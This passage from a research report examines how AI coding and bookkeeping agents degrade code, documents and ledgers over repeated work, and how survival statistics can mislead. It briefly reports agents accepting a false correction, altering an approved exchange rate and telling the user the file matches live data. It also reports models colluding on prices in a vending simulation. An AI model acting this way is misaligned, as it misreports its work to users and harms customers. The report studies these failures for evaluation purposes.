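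Only the first two remove harm, and only the first shows that anyone is looking for it. This difference matters for predictions because a young project that rewrites half its files every few months will lose many flaws by accident, but fewer once its code changes less often.

The tracking program also made errors. The accuracy figures for the hand-checked sample of 99 flaws imply that it declared 54 gone, nine of which were still present, and 45 present, six of which were gone. By that count, nearly half of the sample had survived, about twice the 22.7 percent in the full data. The researchers drew the sample from individual commits, so commits with hundreds of flaws may have influenced it less than they influenced the overall percentage. If so, a flaw from a typical commit is more likely to survive than the 22.7 percent suggests.

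The number of surviving flaws grew from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. This rapid monthly growth is only weak evidence of how quickly flaws accumulate per action, because the number of AI commits was also growing quickly. Almost half of the commits were less than three months old.

AI commits also fixed 439,817 code smells, slightly more than the 432,748 they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. The comparison somewhat favours fixes, because a new flaw counted only if it was on a changed line, while an old one only had to disappear. Liu and colleagues have no human baseline, so the 22.7 percent alone can't show whether AI's flaws last unusually long. They cite a study of projects that adopted Cursor, which did have a baseline and found a lasting rise in complexity, and earlier research in which smells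 in human-written code lingered for a long time.

### Whether the indicators track cost

Orlanski and colleagues give the most direct reason to doubt the erosion score in their appendix, where they checked whether a program's score at one checkpoint predicted the agent's results at the next. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Indicator | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
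|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated code | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion had almost no relationship with success at the next checkpoint, and only a weak one with its cost. Changing the cutoff of 10 or the weight given to length made little difference. Line count was a better predictor. This gives verbosity some practical importance, since redundant lines make a program longer. But later checkpoints have different tasks as well as longer programs, so length may be a proxy for difficulty.

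To separate the two, researchers need to give an agent the same task on two versions of the code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* with a method called CodeThread. They started with existing benchmark tasks, each pairing a real project with a problem to solve. They emptied the functions relevant to the problem, keeping only their names and inputs, and asked an agent to rewrite them. They kept the agent's version only if it passed all the tests that the human original passed and if it did not already solve the benchmark problem. Then an agent tried to solve that problem twice, once on the human code and once on the agent's code, with the same tests both times.

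They ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5 on four benchmarks. In 12 of the 16 model-benchmark combinations, agents solved fewer tasks on agent code than on human code. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM 4.7, which solved 45.2 percent of SWE-Bench Pro tasks on human code and 32.0 percent on agent code. The average drop across all 16 combinations was about 4 points. Some of the results are very noisy. Claude did 6.2 points better on agent code on FeatBench, but that comparison had 16 tasks, so the difference is a single task.

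Patel and colleagues then examined the cases in which the agent succeeded on one version and failed on the other. In 64 percent of them, the agent succeeded on the human code. They measured the inherited code on four standard metrics and tested whether differences between the two versions predicted which one the agent would succeed on. The metrics were cyclomatic complexity, a related score that penalises nesting, and two measures of code volume. None had a detectable effect.

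Sometimes the agent's version handled bad input or errors differently from the human one, and the existing tests did not detect the change. For example, it might quietly return an empty value where the original raised an error. In those cases, the odds that only the human version led to success were 1.83 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 2.92). A language model rated such changes as a direct contributor to about a fifth of the failures it examined, which leaves most of them unexplained.

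These results do not rule out an effect of complexity. The interval for cyclomatic complexity runs from 0.53 to 1.61, which is wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction. The agents had also rewritten only a few functions in each project, within a structure that people had designed. A program that agents have extended for a year could have problems that this kind of comparison would not reveal.

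### The same task from two histories

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents' changes build up for slightly longer. Its benchmark, SWE-Maintain, contains 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempts each change after the first twice, once starting from the code as the project's developers left it after the earlier changes, and once from the code as the agent itself left it.

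*Y*ᴰ is 1 when the agent solves a task starting from the developers' history and 0 when it fails, and *Y*ᴬ records the same outcome when it starts from its own history. The effect of building on its own work is the average of *Y*ᴬ − *Y*ᴰ. Because the task is the same in both runs, its difficulty cancels out. The researchers first replayed the developers' changes to make sure that all earlier tests kept passing, except a few that a later change had deliberately made obsolete. If an earlier test fails in the agent's history, the cause is therefore something the agent did or failed to do.

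Five coding systems, each tested with GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 1,996 pairs of runs. When agents built on their own earlier changes, they solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks (confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2), and the drop appeared in all ten combinations of system and model. On the first change of each sequence, where both runs start from identical code, the agents' own runs scored 1.8 points higher, so chance differences between runs do not explain the later losses. Those runs were 4.0 points behind at the second change and 7.2 behind at the third.

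The researchers then split the pairs by whether the agent's starting code passed the tests for the earlier changes.

| Agent's starting code | Pairs | Difference in new tasks solved | Difference in new tasks solved with all earlier tests passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | −21.9 points |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | −1.4 points | +2.3 points |
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | −14.0 points |

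The first group makes up 68 percent of the pairs and contributes 0.68 × 7.6, or about 5.1 of the 5.6 points. Only 1.9 percent of the runs in which agents inherited a failing test ended with all tests passing. In one project, an agent wrote a function that split text into lines but lost the line endings, which failed the hidden tests. It reused the same logic elsewhere in its next task and failed again. It solved that second task when it started from the developers' code instead of its own.

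That repair rate would probably be higher in ordinary work, because here the agents could not see the tests fail and nobody had asked them to look for old faults. Some of the failures were not damage in the usual sense. In 28 percent of cases, the agent had produced no valid change for the previous task, so the tests failed because a feature was missing. In 26 percent, the failures involved missing names or mismatched interfaces, which can happen when working code does not use the names the developers chose. But agents also solved fewer new tasks, by 4.4 percentage points, when the inherited code ran but gave wrong answers.

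Code that passed the earlier tests had no measurable disadvantage. After removing tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved, Pan and colleagues found a difference of +2.7 points (interval −0.5 to +6.1) when success required all tests to pass. They conclude that this rules out a disadvantage larger than half a point, which is true for this stricter definition of success. For the new task alone, the difference was −1.1 points (interval −3.8 to +1.6), so a larger disadvantage remains possible.

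This may conflict only slightly with CodeThread, where agents did worse on agent-written code even though it had also passed the existing tests. An average drop of about 4 points is close to the edge of that second interval. Patel and colleagues also used older models, and the changes in error handling that they found are the kind of fault that passes one set of tests and fails the next.

Pan and colleagues describe another case, in which an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developers defined the missing names once for the whole file, while the agent replaced them only where the current task needed it. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. Later code in the project relied on the shared definitions, and in the agent's version, 8 of 10 tests failed on an unrelated task.

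### What this means for counting code smells

Neither experiment found that the usual measures of code quality predict trouble. Pan and colleagues tested six properties of the agent's earlier changes, including their size and complexity, and none was clearly associated with failures that occurred only on the agent's own history. The tasks they analysed included only 36 such failures, so this is weak evidence that these properties have no effect. But the best evidence of harm in either study comes from how the code behaves, such as when it fails an old test or handles an error differently.

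A raw count of static-analysis warnings mostly measures code smells, which made up nearly nine in ten of the flaws in the study by Liu and colleagues. It also counts an unused variable the same as an undefined one that crashes the program. In that study, a team could have reduced its total by deleting unused variables while its security problems increased. Reporting smells, correctness problems and security problems separately is more informative, as is rerunning the tests for every earlier task after each change. If an old test starts failing, the team knows which change to examine. The tests also have to keep improving, because the scheduling library would have passed this check twice.

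Duplication and complexity are still worth watching. The experiments followed code through only two or three changes, and the changes in SWE-Maintain were small, with a median length of 17 lines in the developers' own versions. The faults that Juergens and colleagues traced to inconsistent copies appear only when someone needs to change every copy, which may take years. A 240-line function may also cause more trouble for people than for agents.

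*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested how code written with an AI assistant affects the people who later extend it. Of the 151 participants, 95 percent were professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second, new participants extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase without AI. They took about as long and produced code of about the same quality whether or not the original developer had used AI, and neither difference was statistically significant.

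The experiment dates from late 2024, before coding agents were common, so a person had guided the assistant and could correct its work. Participants also inherited only one feature of AI-assisted code. The experiment is good evidence that a single round of such help does not noticeably burden the next developer, but it provides little evidence about code that agents have extended twenty times. One of its quality measures was CodeHealth, a score based on more than 25 code smells. Borg and colleagues report that in their earlier studies, poor scores were correlated with higher maintenance costs and more defects. Borg works for CodeScene, which sells the tool, and the correlation could also arise because difficult parts of a program tend to have both smells and defects. Still, it is evidence from real projects that smells can indicate code that costs more to maintain, even if they do not explain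 why an agent fails at its next task.

### Repairing now or waiting for better agents

Teams that rely heavily on agents have had to decide how much code cleanup to do. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. In five months, three engineers, later seven, used the coding agent Codex to produce about a million lines of code and merge roughly 1,500 pull requests. Codex copied patterns already in the program, including poor ones, which fits GitHub's warning that copies lead to more copies.

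At first, the team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop", but it could not keep up. The engineers then wrote down rules, such as using shared code instead of writing new helper functions, and set Codex to search regularly for violations and propose small corrections. A person can review most corrections in under a minute. Other automated checks limit file sizes and restrict which parts of the program may depend on each other.

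Lopopolo compares technical debt to a high-interest loan and says it is almost always better to pay it off continuously. He makes a good case that regular cleaning is practical, but gives no measurements of duplication or complexity before and after the change. The account also comes from the company that sells the agent. Lopopolo says the team does not know how the design of such a program will hold up over years.

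The opposite view is that old technical debt can wait, because better agents will repair it with less work. Waiting makes sense if it saves more repair work than the debt adds in the meantime. In an invented example, merging a group of duplicate functions takes 10 hours today and will take 5 a year from now, so waiting a year saves 5 hours. If the copies cause 20 minutes of extra work a month, they add 4 hours over the year, and waiting is better. At 30 minutes a month they add 6 hours, and merging now is better. If agents keep copying the duplicates during that year, there will also be more of them to merge. But better agents might cope more easily with messy code, which would reduce the extra work it causes.

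The available evidence is indirect. The OpenAI team's one-minute reviews and AI commits' removal of hundreds of thousands of code smells show that agents can already do routine cleaning with little effort. Faults in behaviour look harder to fix, since AI commits added more correctness and security problems than they fixed. Newer models do not always leave cleaner code. With the minimal prompt in the tests by Orlanski and colleagues, erosion fell from 73 percent for GPT 5.2 Codex to 49 percent for GPT 5.5, but rose from 70 percent for Opus 4.5 to 76 percent for Opus 4.7. A direct test would give the same neglected program to older and newer agents and compare the resources each used to repair it, including the time people needed to check the result.

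## Documents, records and accounts kept by agents

When an agent breaks a program, a test that used to pass may fail. Contracts, customer records and ledgers rarely come with tests, and a wrong amount in a ledger looks much like a right one. Finding the damage requires a correct version to compare against, which nobody has for most edits. Only a few experiments have followed the same document or set of accounts through many changes. In the most detailed of them, harm accumulated mostly through occasional large errors rather than small, steady losses like those of the Vancouver index.

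### Measuring damage without a reference answer

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) uses only edits that a second instruction can undo, so it needs no reference answers. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation. Each of its 310 work environments is built around real documents from the internet and includes five to ten pairs of instructions, along with some related files that the model does not need.

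One environment uses the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In one pair of instructions, the model must first split the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, then merge the files back into one, in date order. It receives the instructions in separate sessions and has no memory of the first session in the second. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so anything missing or different is the model's error, and nobody has to prepare a correct version of the split files.

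Together, the two edits make a round trip, and the researchers chained ten round trips, or 20 interactions. If *s* is the original document and *ŝ*ₘ is the version after *m* round trips, the score after *k* interactions is

RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*ₖ⸝₂),

where sim is a measure of similarity from 0 to 1. An ordinary text comparison would be misleading here. Changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does no harm, while changing it to 800 g ruins the recipe. For each domain, the researchers therefore wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares their meaning. For recipes, the ingredients count for 40 percent of the score, the steps for 40 percent and the tips for 20 percent. If a recipe came back with perfect steps but scored 0.75 for ingredients and 0.5 for tips (invented figures), its total would be 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.8.

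A round trip can miss errors. If a model splitting expenses by category puts a train ticket in the office supplies file, merging the files by date still puts the entry back where it was, so the score is perfect even though the split was wrong. A model that ignored both instructions would also get a perfect score. To check whether models had skipped the work, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 examine 12,409 edits. The models had attempted at least part of the task in 93.8 percent of them, but only part in 16.7 percent, which probably made those edits easier to reverse. Missed errors and partial attempts both make the scores too high. On the other hand, few users would ask for all the reversals, so 20 interactions may contain only ten edits that anyone would want.

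### Losses over 20 interactions

The researchers tested 19 models. This table gives percentage scores for the three best and for two others that started level. The last column shows what the final score would have been if every round trip had preserved the same share as the first.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72 |
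| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 56 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 39 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 41 |

The similarity score fell by an average of about 25 points for the three best models and about 50 points across all 19. A 25-point drop does not mean that a quarter of the words had changed.

Python was the main exception. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions, and 17 of the 19 models met this standard for Python. The best model overall, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met it in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose. The Python result is compatible with agents' code getting worse as they repeatedly extend it, because DELEGATE-52 tests whether a program comes back intact, not whether new code is well designed.

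A short test would have missed most of the effect that document length and unneeded files had on GPT 5.4's scores. After two interactions, the model scored 97.3 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and 90.1 on documents of about 10,000. After 20 interactions, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9, so the gap had grown from 7 points to more than 31. Removing the unneeded files made almost no difference after the first round trip, but it raised the final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

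Four GPT models did worse when the researchers gave them simple tools for reading files, writing files and running code, even though tools let an agent change one line and leave the rest alone. Their scores were an average of 6 points lower after 20 interactions, with GPT 5.4 falling from 71.5 to 68.3. In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper, the programmer Simon Willison objected that reading a whole file and writing it out again is the same round trip as working without tools, with an extra step. This criticism is fair for about half of GPT 5.4's edits, since it edited by writing files in 49 percent of cases, by running code in 45 percent, and by a combination in the rest. GPT 4.1, which lost the most from having tools, used code alone in only 10 percent.

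Microsoft, where the researchers work, responded to the discussion in May 2026. Its *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* calls DELEGATE-52 a stress test and warns against treating the test's tools as representative of commercial products. Microsoft says those products can reduce the damage by checking their work and using tools made for specific file types. That is plausible, but the note gives no measurements of how much these methods help.

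### Why the losses slow down

If Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 96.8 percent on each of the ten round trips, as it did on the first, it would have ended at 0.968¹⁰, or 72 percent. It ended at 80.9 percent. The other models in the table also finished higher than they would have by repeating their first-round rate, so all of them lost a larger share on the first round trip than on average.

This is partly because the work became repetitive. Most environments had fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so later round trips reused earlier pairs. In a separate experiment, GPT 5.4 repeated a single pair ten times, and its score fell from 94.0 after the first round trip to 87.1 after the last. When it cycled through different pairs on the same kind of documents, its score fell from 94.7 to 66.9. An agent that does the same job every day may therefore do much less damage than one with varied work. Bookkeeping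 falls between the two, because the tasks repeat every month but the transactions are new.

Differences between documents can also slow the average decline. In an invented example, a model preserves three quarters of its documents perfectly and keeps 87.2 percent of the content of each of the others on every round trip. The average after one round trip is 96.8, the same as Gemini's. After ten round trips, the fragile documents have shrunk to 0.872¹⁰, or 25 percent, while the others stay at 100, so the average is 81. The decline slows because the fragile documents have already lost most of their content, not because any document has become safer.

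When the test was extended from 20 interactions to 100, GPT 5.4 lost 27 points in the first 20 and another 14 in the next 80. The average loss fell from about 1.4 points per interaction to less than 0.2, but the later interactions were all repeats, so the loss could be much higher in varied work.

### Large errors behind a smooth average

An average score can fall smoothly even if no single document's score does. Suppose ten documents each lose 30 points in a single round trip, a different one for each document. The average falls by 3 points per round trip, as if all ten were slowly decaying.

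In DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues found that critical failures, which they define as round trips that lower a document's score by at least 10 points, caused more than 80 percent of the total loss for every model. They reject the idea that documents die "by a thousand cuts". Their figures also show how much a typical run (one model working through one environment) lost outside these failures.

| Model | Runs with a critical failure | Points lost per run | Lost in critical failures | Lost in smaller drops |
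|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.1% | 22.2 | 19.2 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.7% | 30.9 | 26.6 | 4.3 |
| GPT 5.4 | 55.2% | 32.7 | 26.4 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 61.3% | 42.8 | 37.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT 5 | 71.5% | 54.9 | 51.0 | 3.9 |

The totals are slightly larger than the net losses because scores sometimes recovered. Gemini lost an average of 19.2 points to critical failures over all runs, but only 38.1 percent of runs had any, so those runs must have lost about 50 points on average. Most of Gemini's documents had little damage and a minority were badly corrupted, so few scored near the average of 80.9.

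Critical failures also explain why GPT 5 finished almost 16 points below Kimi K2.5, a gap that could not be predicted from their equal first scores. GPT 5 lost slightly fewer points than Kimi to smaller drops, and critical failures affected fewer of its runs in the first round trip (14.9 percent, against 18.5 percent for Kimi). By the end, however, 71.5 percent of GPT 5's runs had had at least one critical failure, compared with 61.3 percent of Kimi's.

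The cutoff of 10 points is somewhat arbitrary, since a document that loses 9 points twice has no critical failure. A large drop may also come from many errors, such as a whole column of wrongly converted amounts, or from one error in an important place. The researchers could only measure the document after both edits, so they cannot tell which edit did the damage.

Still, this pattern matters for choosing safeguards, because limiting the harm from each edit would help a lot here. If a reviewer had caught and reversed every round trip that lowered the score by 10 points or more, Gemini's loss would have fallen from 22.2 points to about 3, assuming the edits went well when repeated. A critical failure also happens on a specific date, as the deletion of the backup did. Modeling a path that mixes jumps with gradual decline is a separate statistical problem.

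In practice, reviewers have no original to compare with, because they wanted the document to change. They could count the entries before and after, but that mainly reveals deletions. Laban and colleagues used such a count to separate deletion from corruption. For example, if a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 95 and scores 0.80, the missing entries account for 0.05 of the loss and wrong entries account for the other 0.15. Deletion caused 70 to 73 percent of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, the two weakest models, but only 22 to 27 percent for the two Claude models, so the damage that remained as models improved was harder to see.

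### Records edited by newer models

DELEGATE-52's published results cover models available in April 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them. GPT 4o ended with a score of 14.7, while GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, ended with 71.5. Current models would probably lose less on the same test than these figures suggest.

Agents still damage files in later tests of other kinds. *DocOps* (July 2026), a document-editing benchmark, reports that agents performed substantially worse on longer tasks that required them to track earlier steps and preserve a document's structure.

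*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (September 2026) tested what agents do when someone wrongly tells them that correct work is wrong. In 35 percent of runs, GPT-5.6-Sol admitted to a mistake it had not made and then damaged the work. In one task, a user pasted in a line supposedly showing that the approved exchange rate from dollars to euros had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. GPT-5.6-Sol had a second agent change the rate, checked that nothing else in the file had changed, and told the user that the file now matched the live data. Grok-4.5 read the record stating that 0.92 was the approved rate but still accepted the false claim and ordered the same change. The run ended before the second agent made it.

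The change to the rate is a single action with an exact date, but its cost depends on how often the company uses the rate. If the company converts $10,000 a day (an invented figure), it records €8,800 instead of €9,200, and the total discrepancy grows by €400 every day until someone corrects the rate. Checking the size of the edit would not have helped, since only one number had changed. The test deliberately misled the agents, so the 35 percent is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work.

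### Keeping a company's books

Bookkeeping errors carry over because each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. In July 2025, the AI accounting company Penrose published AccountingBench, which tested agents on this over a year. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the benchmark used a real business's books and compared the agents' work with a human accountant's. The agents had to close the books every month, which the accounting firm GMA CPA describes as making sure that internal records match bank statements, what customers owe and what the company owes its suppliers.

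Penrose reported that the agents' balances began within about 1 percent of the accountant's and later diverged by more than 15 percent. A test of the first month alone would have made the agents look almost as good as the accountant. If the gap had grown by one percentage point a month, it would have reached only 12 percent by the end of the year, so the later errors must have been larger. The agents could have gradually worsened or made a few big mistakes, and the two percentages are not enough to tell which. The figures also come from a single company and from models that have long been superseded.

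Newer accounting tests use better models and more tasks, but they do not let errors carry over. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions, set in ten invented companies. Experts wrote an average of 13.7 pass-or-fail criteria for each task. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4 percent of the criteria overall and 59.4 percent on reconciliation tasks. Each model attempted every task eight times, and none got more than 2.6 percent of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts.

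The benchmark freezes each company at the end of a particular month, so an error in one task never affects the next. The results suggest that an unsupervised agent would often add errors to a ledger, but they cannot show how fast the total would grow, which depends on whether the errors cancel out and whether later work corrects them. A failed criterion may also concern an explanation rather than a ledger entry. Mercor produced the benchmark with Ramp, which has its own accounting agent.

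*Crypto Accounting Bench* (2026) is closer to real bookkeeping in one respect, because its correct answers are entries that seven organisations posted in their ledgers. But it tests one transaction at a time, so it cannot measure how errors accumulate either.

### How seldom agents check the accounts

An agent can also lose track of a company's finances by not checking them. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) used their benchmark, EnterpriseArena, to have agents manage the finances of a simulated consumer lender for 132 months. The company starts with $15 million, and a run ends if the company has no cash left. Each month, an agent can make up to 20 enquiries, such as asking for the cash balance or past reports, and then take one action: close the books, try to raise money or pass.

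Only closing the books produces accurate financial statements. Without it, the agent can still see how much cash there is, but it has to work out whether the company is profitable and what it owes from scattered records and old reports. The agents rarely closed the books, whereas two experienced finance professionals did so almost every month.

| | Share of actions: closing the books | Share of actions: passing | Runs that lasted 132 months |
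|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94.3% | 2.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.1% | 58.4% | 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 69.5% | 20% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20.1% | 76.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 82.9% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.6% | 99.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.0% | 94.8% | 20% |

Closing the books made up about 12.5 percent of actions on average across all 11 models. Han and colleagues report that only 16 percent of the agents' runs lasted the full 132 months, although the survival rates they list for the individual models average 19 percent.

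The rules force agents to choose between closing the books and raising money, which real companies can do in the same month. This does not explain the agents' behaviour, because on average they passed in about 81 percent of months, when they could have closed the books without giving up a chance to raise money. GPT 5.4 looked into the company's situation at the start, relied on the same ageing information for more than two years and did almost nothing until the cash ran out, on average after 43 months. Qwen3.5-397B made nearly four enquiries a month, many of them forecasts, but never closed the books.

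It is less clear that closing the books more often would have saved the company. Qwen3.5-9B closed the books most often and survived most often, but Gemini 3.1 Pro survived more often than Claude Haiku 4.5 while closing them far less. The human experts also built up a large cash reserve before the economy worsened in months 40 to 60, when most failures came. There were only two experts and a handful of runs per model, and newer models may behave differently.

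Checking is also easier in the simulation than in reality, because the statements are always correct. An agent in a real company would have to both choose to check, which EnterpriseArena tests, and check well, which AccountingBench tests.

### Businesses run by agents

A business's cash balance is a simple indicator of financial drift. In Vending-Bench 2, a benchmark from the AI testing company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and deals with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The only headline score is the agent's final balance, averaged over five runs. This score doesn't show how the balance changed during the year, so an agent that profits steadily can get the same score as one that loses heavily and then recovers.

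An agent's account balance doesn't show harm to anyone else. In a simulated competition, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival vending machines and could email each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that they began coordinating their prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. If the coordination raised prices, part of the models' profits came from customers paying more, and a rising balance would have hidden that harm.

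AI agents running real shops have lost money both gradually and suddenly. In mid-2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude run a small office shop in San Francisco, an experiment called Project Vend. IntuitionLabs writes that the shop lost money at first because of a discount scheme and other errors. Losses from discounts build up gradually. Futurism describes a kiosk in a newspaper's offices, perhaps the bankrupt vending business mentioned earlier, where the agent started with $1,000 and bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. With so little money, a few such purchases were enough to ruin the business.

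Balances can also fall through bad luck. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reports on KellyBench, a test by the company General Reasoning in which eight AI systems bet through a simulated Premier League season. Systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money. A good bettor can have a losing season too, so a falling balance is weaker evidence of bad decisions in betting than in a shop that sells below cost.

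### What real deployments have not yet shown

None of these studies followed a company's live accounts while an agent kept them for months. AccountingBench used a real company's data, but only to test agents against books that an accountant had already prepared. The shops were real, but the published reports on them describe memorable mistakes and final losses, not how often the agent made errors or how often someone corrected them. The simulations also don't show how fast harm would build up in ordinary use. DELEGATE-52 has no human reviewer, and a real user might notice a ruined document at once or pass it on unread.

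Useful evidence would include a log of every entry an agent made or changed, and regular reconciliation against bank statements. It would also have to include corrections, because the discrepancy that remains after them does not show the errors that were fixed. Companies that use agents for bookkeeping may already have much of this information, because they have to reconcile their accounts.

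## Where survival methods fail

A company comparing two safeguards may ask which one lets an agent run longer without an incident. Survival methods suit that question well if an incident has a definite date. When harm accumulates, the company can get a precise answer to a question it didn't mean to ask. This can happen in seven ways, most of which have partial remedies. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have long tried to date gradual decline. The worked examples below use invented numbers.

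### No incident in 200 deployments

Suppose a company runs 200 deployments of an agent for a year and records no incident. The Kaplan–Meier estimate falls only when an event occurs, so it stays at 1 all year even if the risk isn't zero. If each deployment has a probability *p* of an incident during the year, the probability that all 200 avoid one is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰, which equals 0.05 when *p* is 1.49 percent. A higher risk would have produced at least one incident more than 95 percent of the time, so 1.49 percent is the 95 percent upper bound.

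*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, gives a shortcut called the rule of three. If no event occurs in *n* cases, the upper bound on the event rate is about 3/*n*. For the 200 cases here, that is 3/200, or 1.5 percent.

Suppose the amount of duplicated code doubled in all 200 programs over the same year. The bound is still correct, because it concerns incidents and there were none, but it doesn't measure duplication. A larger study of 2,000 deployments with no incidents would look even more reassuring, because the bound would fall to 0.15 percent, even if duplication had doubled in every deployment.

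The guide warns reviewers not to conclude from zero detected events that a treatment is harmless, and tells them to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. An analyst can adjust the bound for the share of incidents that are detected. If the company notices only one incident in four, the 1.5 percent bound covers only incidents it would notice, and the bound on all incidents is 6 percent. To estimate the share it notices, the company could plant harmless faults and count how many are reported, much as Wu exposed 67 useless checks by deliberately breaking something. This adjustment doesn't help with duplication, which involved no incident that could have been detected.

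The bound is also not an estimate of the risk. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, warns that the rule can make side effects that nobody has observed look more common than they are. With 50 deployments, the bound would be 6 percent even for a perfectly safe agent.

### When every action scores zero

Survival methods need a unit that either has or has not had the event. The action is an obvious choice because safeguards usually check single actions. Suppose a reviewer flags any ledger entry that is wrong by more than $5, and an agent makes 10,000 entries that are each 40 cents too high. The reviewer flags none of them, and the ledger ends up off by $4,000. By the rule of three, the probability of a flagged entry is still below 0.03 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

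In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine AI models, all now superseded, on synthetic tasks such as tracking account balances through a series of operations. If an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, independently of the others, it completes a task of *H* steps with probability *r*ᴴ. This survival model, in which the event is the first wrong step, fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of AI model and task. In long runs, however, average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last, so the hazard was not constant. Agents rarely recovered from an error, but no intermediate step looked unusual on its own. Mittal concludes that a monitor that checks only the final result will miss the problem until the run has failed.

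Mittal's projections also show that an average hazard can be a poor guide to any particular deployment. They give a 42 percent success rate for eight-step tasks, based on an average *r* of 0.61, but 0.61⁸ is only about 2 percent. The higher figure probably comes from averaging separate curves, some of them for combinations of model and task with almost no errors.

In those tasks, a simulator had the right answer, so a check at every step could have found the first error. Such a check would not catch the twenty unnecessary date functions described earlier, because every commit that added one was correct and the harm exists only in the program as a whole.

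The unit an analyst chooses, such as a whole program or a whole account, affects the results even when the event is clear. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed code that 2,794 merged pull requests had added to 215 public projects and recorded when a later commit first changed or deleted it. By the end of 2025, later commits had modified 34.5 percent of the lines written by people but 88.2 percent of the files that people's pull requests had touched, because a file counts as modified if any part of it changes.

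The comparison between agents and people also differed between lines and files. The *hazard ratio*, which here is the agents' hazard divided by the people's, was 0.83 for lines (95 percent confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93), so agents' lines were modified more slowly. For files, it was 0.97 (0.90 to 1.04), so there was no detectable difference.

A program's total also has no event until someone chooses a limit for it.

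### Two safeguards and a choice of limit

Suppose the level of harm after *t* weeks is 2 + *t* under safeguard A and 8 + 0.5*t* under safeguard B. Harm starts higher under B but grows half as fast. It reaches a limit *c* after *c* − 2 weeks under A and 2 × (*c* − 8) weeks under B.

| Limit | A reaches it | B reaches it | Lasts longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Week 8 | Week 4 | A |
| 14 | Week 12 | Week 12 | Neither |
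| 20 | Week 18 | Week 24 | B |

A lasts longer at any limit below 14, and B lasts longer at any limit above it. Each row is correct, but if an analyst reports only one, the choice of limit determines the result of the comparison. In a deployment that runs for years, B's lower slope will matter far more than its worse start.

Safeguards can affect the starting level of harm and how fast it grows differently. The anti-slop prompt tested by Orlanski and colleagues lowered the starting level of erosion but had little effect on how fast it rose. Many kidney treatments also cause an immediate change in kidney function that differs from their long-term effect, and trials often record when a patient's function has declined by 30 or 40 percent, according to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement*.

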